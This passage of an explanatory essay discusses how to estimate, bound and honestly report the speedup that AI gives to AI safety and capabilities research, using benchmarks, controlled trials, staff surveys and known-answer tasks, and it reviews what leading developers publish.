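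Models also become too capable for the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Once a model reaches the top score on a test, an honest report gives the result as a minimum.

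Trials that compare people with and without AI measure the speedup itself. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI under rules set in advance. A speedup estimate needs the first and the third. Such trials take much more effort than benchmarks because organisers must recruit skilled researchers and find comparable tasks. A trial with 40 two-day tasks would cost $96,000 in wages if AI saved no time and researchers earned $150 an hour, as they did in Anthropic's August study.

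The result also depends on how skilled the participants are, which makes trials from different years hard to compare, and even more on which tasks are chosen. If the organisers pick only tasks with automatic tests, an expensive trial leaves the same work unmeasured as a cheap benchmark. A trial can reduce this bias by including fuzzy tasks and having experts judge the results blind, though it still leaves out tasks that are hard to supervise.

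Comparisons of people with agents often go wrong by comparing one side's best attempt with the other side's average. The best of many attempts will look better than the average one even if both sides are equally good. Signs of this problem are the word "best" on only one side, or very different numbers of attempts, as in the August study's human baseline. Researchers can avoid it by giving both sides the same number of attempts, or by reporting the best and the median for each.

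### Finding a range for the rest

Staff surveys are the quickest way to get a range for the unmeasured part. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers about each kind of task separately, including designing experiments, analyzing data and reviewing AI output, and comparing safety teams' answers with those of capabilities teams. This takes little extra work because most companies already survey their staff.

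The questions need careful wording. A researcher who reports a "50% speedup" may mean 1.5x, or that the work takes half the time, which is 2x. Asking for hours saved is clearer, but someone still has to convert the answer into a speedup. If a person works 40 hours a week and AI saves 10, the same work would have taken 50 hours without AI, so the speedup is 1.25x.

Surveys can also miss whole tasks. Researchers may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it, and a questionnaire written last year may have no category for reading agents' logs. People may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. METR's objection that staff rarely give calibrated answers also applies here. Surveys can cover work that is hard to measure, but their estimates depend on respondents' unreliable judgment.

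This makes survey answers better suited to a range than to a single figure. In the example, the range of 0.8x to 3x could be the middle half of the staff's answers about judgment-heavy work. The report would have to say so, since a reader might otherwise take it for a confidence interval. A large error shared by all the staff would shift the whole range.

Better evidence would come from fuzzy tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of such tasks for testing methods of supervising AI and seeing how well agents perform. Researchers could also use these tasks to measure a speedup by timing the work and adding a group that works without AI.

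The first source is tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. For example, non-experts could assess whether a set of safety papers supports its conclusions, and experts could grade their assessments. Suppose the non-experts take 10 hours without AI and agree with the experts 70% of the time, but with AI they take 4 hours and agree only 60% of the time. The apparent speedup is 2.5, but the work is worse. If they need 7 hours with AI to reach 70% agreement, the speedup at equal quality is about 1.4, and a benchmark of coding tasks wouldn't reveal the gap between 2.5 and 1.4.

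This result may not apply to the people who do the research. AI can help a non-expert a lot just by explaining things an expert already knows, so the expert's speedup could be much smaller. The method also assumes the experts are right, and nobody has shown expertise in judging whether a superhuman AI system is safe.

The second source is research finished after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised the answer, but the organisers know it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project and testing how well agents can continue the work compared with people. To estimate a speedup, the organisers would give an AI assistant to one of two groups of researchers and time how long each group takes to reach a sound conclusion. This test would cover choosing the next experiment and interpreting results, which almost no headline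 figure covers.

When a test reuses finished projects, an agent with web access can look up the published result, and the participants may have heard of it. A team that finds a better direction than the original one may get a low mark for departing from it. The test also leaves out questions that researchers gave up on, where judgment may matter most. The newest models can be tested on the fewest projects, because their training data ends latest. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data for some experiments, but a speedup from an old model is weak evidence about the current one.

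Even a rough test of this kind may be more useful than a precise measurement of coding. Suppose the team knows only that AI makes the verifiable tasks 5 to 20 times as fast and the rest 0.8 to 3 times as fast. The whole project is then 1.6 to 6.1 times as fast. Learning that the verifiable tasks are exactly 10 times as fast would narrow that range to 1.8 to 5.2. Learning instead that the other tasks are 1 to 2 times as fast would narrow it to 1.9 to 4.3.

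### Stating the interval and the gaps

The interval of 1.8x to 5.2x also depends on the assumption that experiments can't replace judgment. If they can partly replace it, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, the same measurements give 3.6x to 6.2x. A report should state which assumption it uses.

The easiest way to make the range misleading is to quote only its upper end, usually with the phrase "up to." "Up to 5.2x" is true, but the 5.2x figure applies only if a team's judgment-heavy work goes three times as fast, which nobody has measured. The midpoint has the same problem, because a speedup of 3.5x would require judgment-heavy work to go about 1.8 times as fast, which is also a guess.

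A report can also mislead by making a speedup seem smaller than the estimate. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 used the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic had a reason for caution, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But giving the estimate and its range would avoid the problem, because a reader who learns only that a figure is below 2 can't tell whether it is 1.2 or 1.97.

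The unit of a speedup needs the same care. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how staff productivity gains translate into faster overall AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. The post's guess is about 5x, if that means everyone works five times as fast. With estimates this far apart, reporting "4x" is close to useless without saying what became four times as large.

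An adequate summary of the 60/40 project would say that AI makes the team's projects an estimated 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast, assuming that experiments don't replace judgment. It would add that the team measured a tenfold speedup on coding and experiments, which took 60% of its hours before AI, and that the range of speedups for the remaining work comes from a staff survey. It would also name any work that the estimate doesn't cover, such as overall safety assessments.

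Reporting what wasn't measured doesn't take much space. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic in a two-minute read that gives the headline figure, the range and the main caveats. METR had to leave out evidence that Anthropic redacted, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A team can list the tasks it couldn't measure in the same way.

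The estimate also needs a date, and the team should revisit the unmeasured part whenever it updates the rest. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human task, such as setting the research direction, could greatly speed up the research while barely changing the measures of automation.

### Whether developers report safety separately

As of late November 2026, no leading developer appears to publish separate speedups for safety and capabilities research. Anthropic comes closest, but its index is a single figure for all its AI research and development, and its separate figures for safety are shares of computing power. Anthropic's June essay separates engineering from research, not safety from capabilities. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there are no standard methods for such measurements.

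OpenAI's figures on its research agents don't separate alignment either. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, proposes that developers compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. OpenAI hopes that sharing this number will support common safety standards. The number could help outsiders see how fast capabilities are advancing, but there is no comparable number for alignment.

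Anthropic could probably publish a rough split between safety and capabilities soon. According to Mowshowitz, the data METR saw at Anthropic included internal surveys of AI's benefits by team, and Chan and colleagues consider team surveys one of the two most straightforward ways to compare safety with capabilities. The results would fit well in the report on its own pace that Anthropic promised in November.

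Even with a separate speedup for each field, it might not be clear which field AI speeds up more. Take the earlier example, where verifiable tasks take 85% of the hours in capabilities research and 60% in safety research. If AI makes those tasks ten times as fast in both fields and the remaining judgment work 0.8 to 3 times as fast, the speedup is 3.7x to 7.4x for capabilities and 1.8x to 5.2x for safety. These intervals overlap, so safety research could be speeding up more, but only if AI helps more with judgment there than in capabilities research. If it helps equally with judgment in both, capabilities research speeds up 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as safety research. A developer should therefore also report a range for this ratio and say whether it assumes that AI helps equally with judgment in both fields.

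Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and they suggest hiring outside organisations to survey staff by a standard method. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and Anthropic says the independent evaluators it intends to embed in the company will monitor those measurements. The evaluators could ask for the time logs and the list of unscored tasks along with the results.
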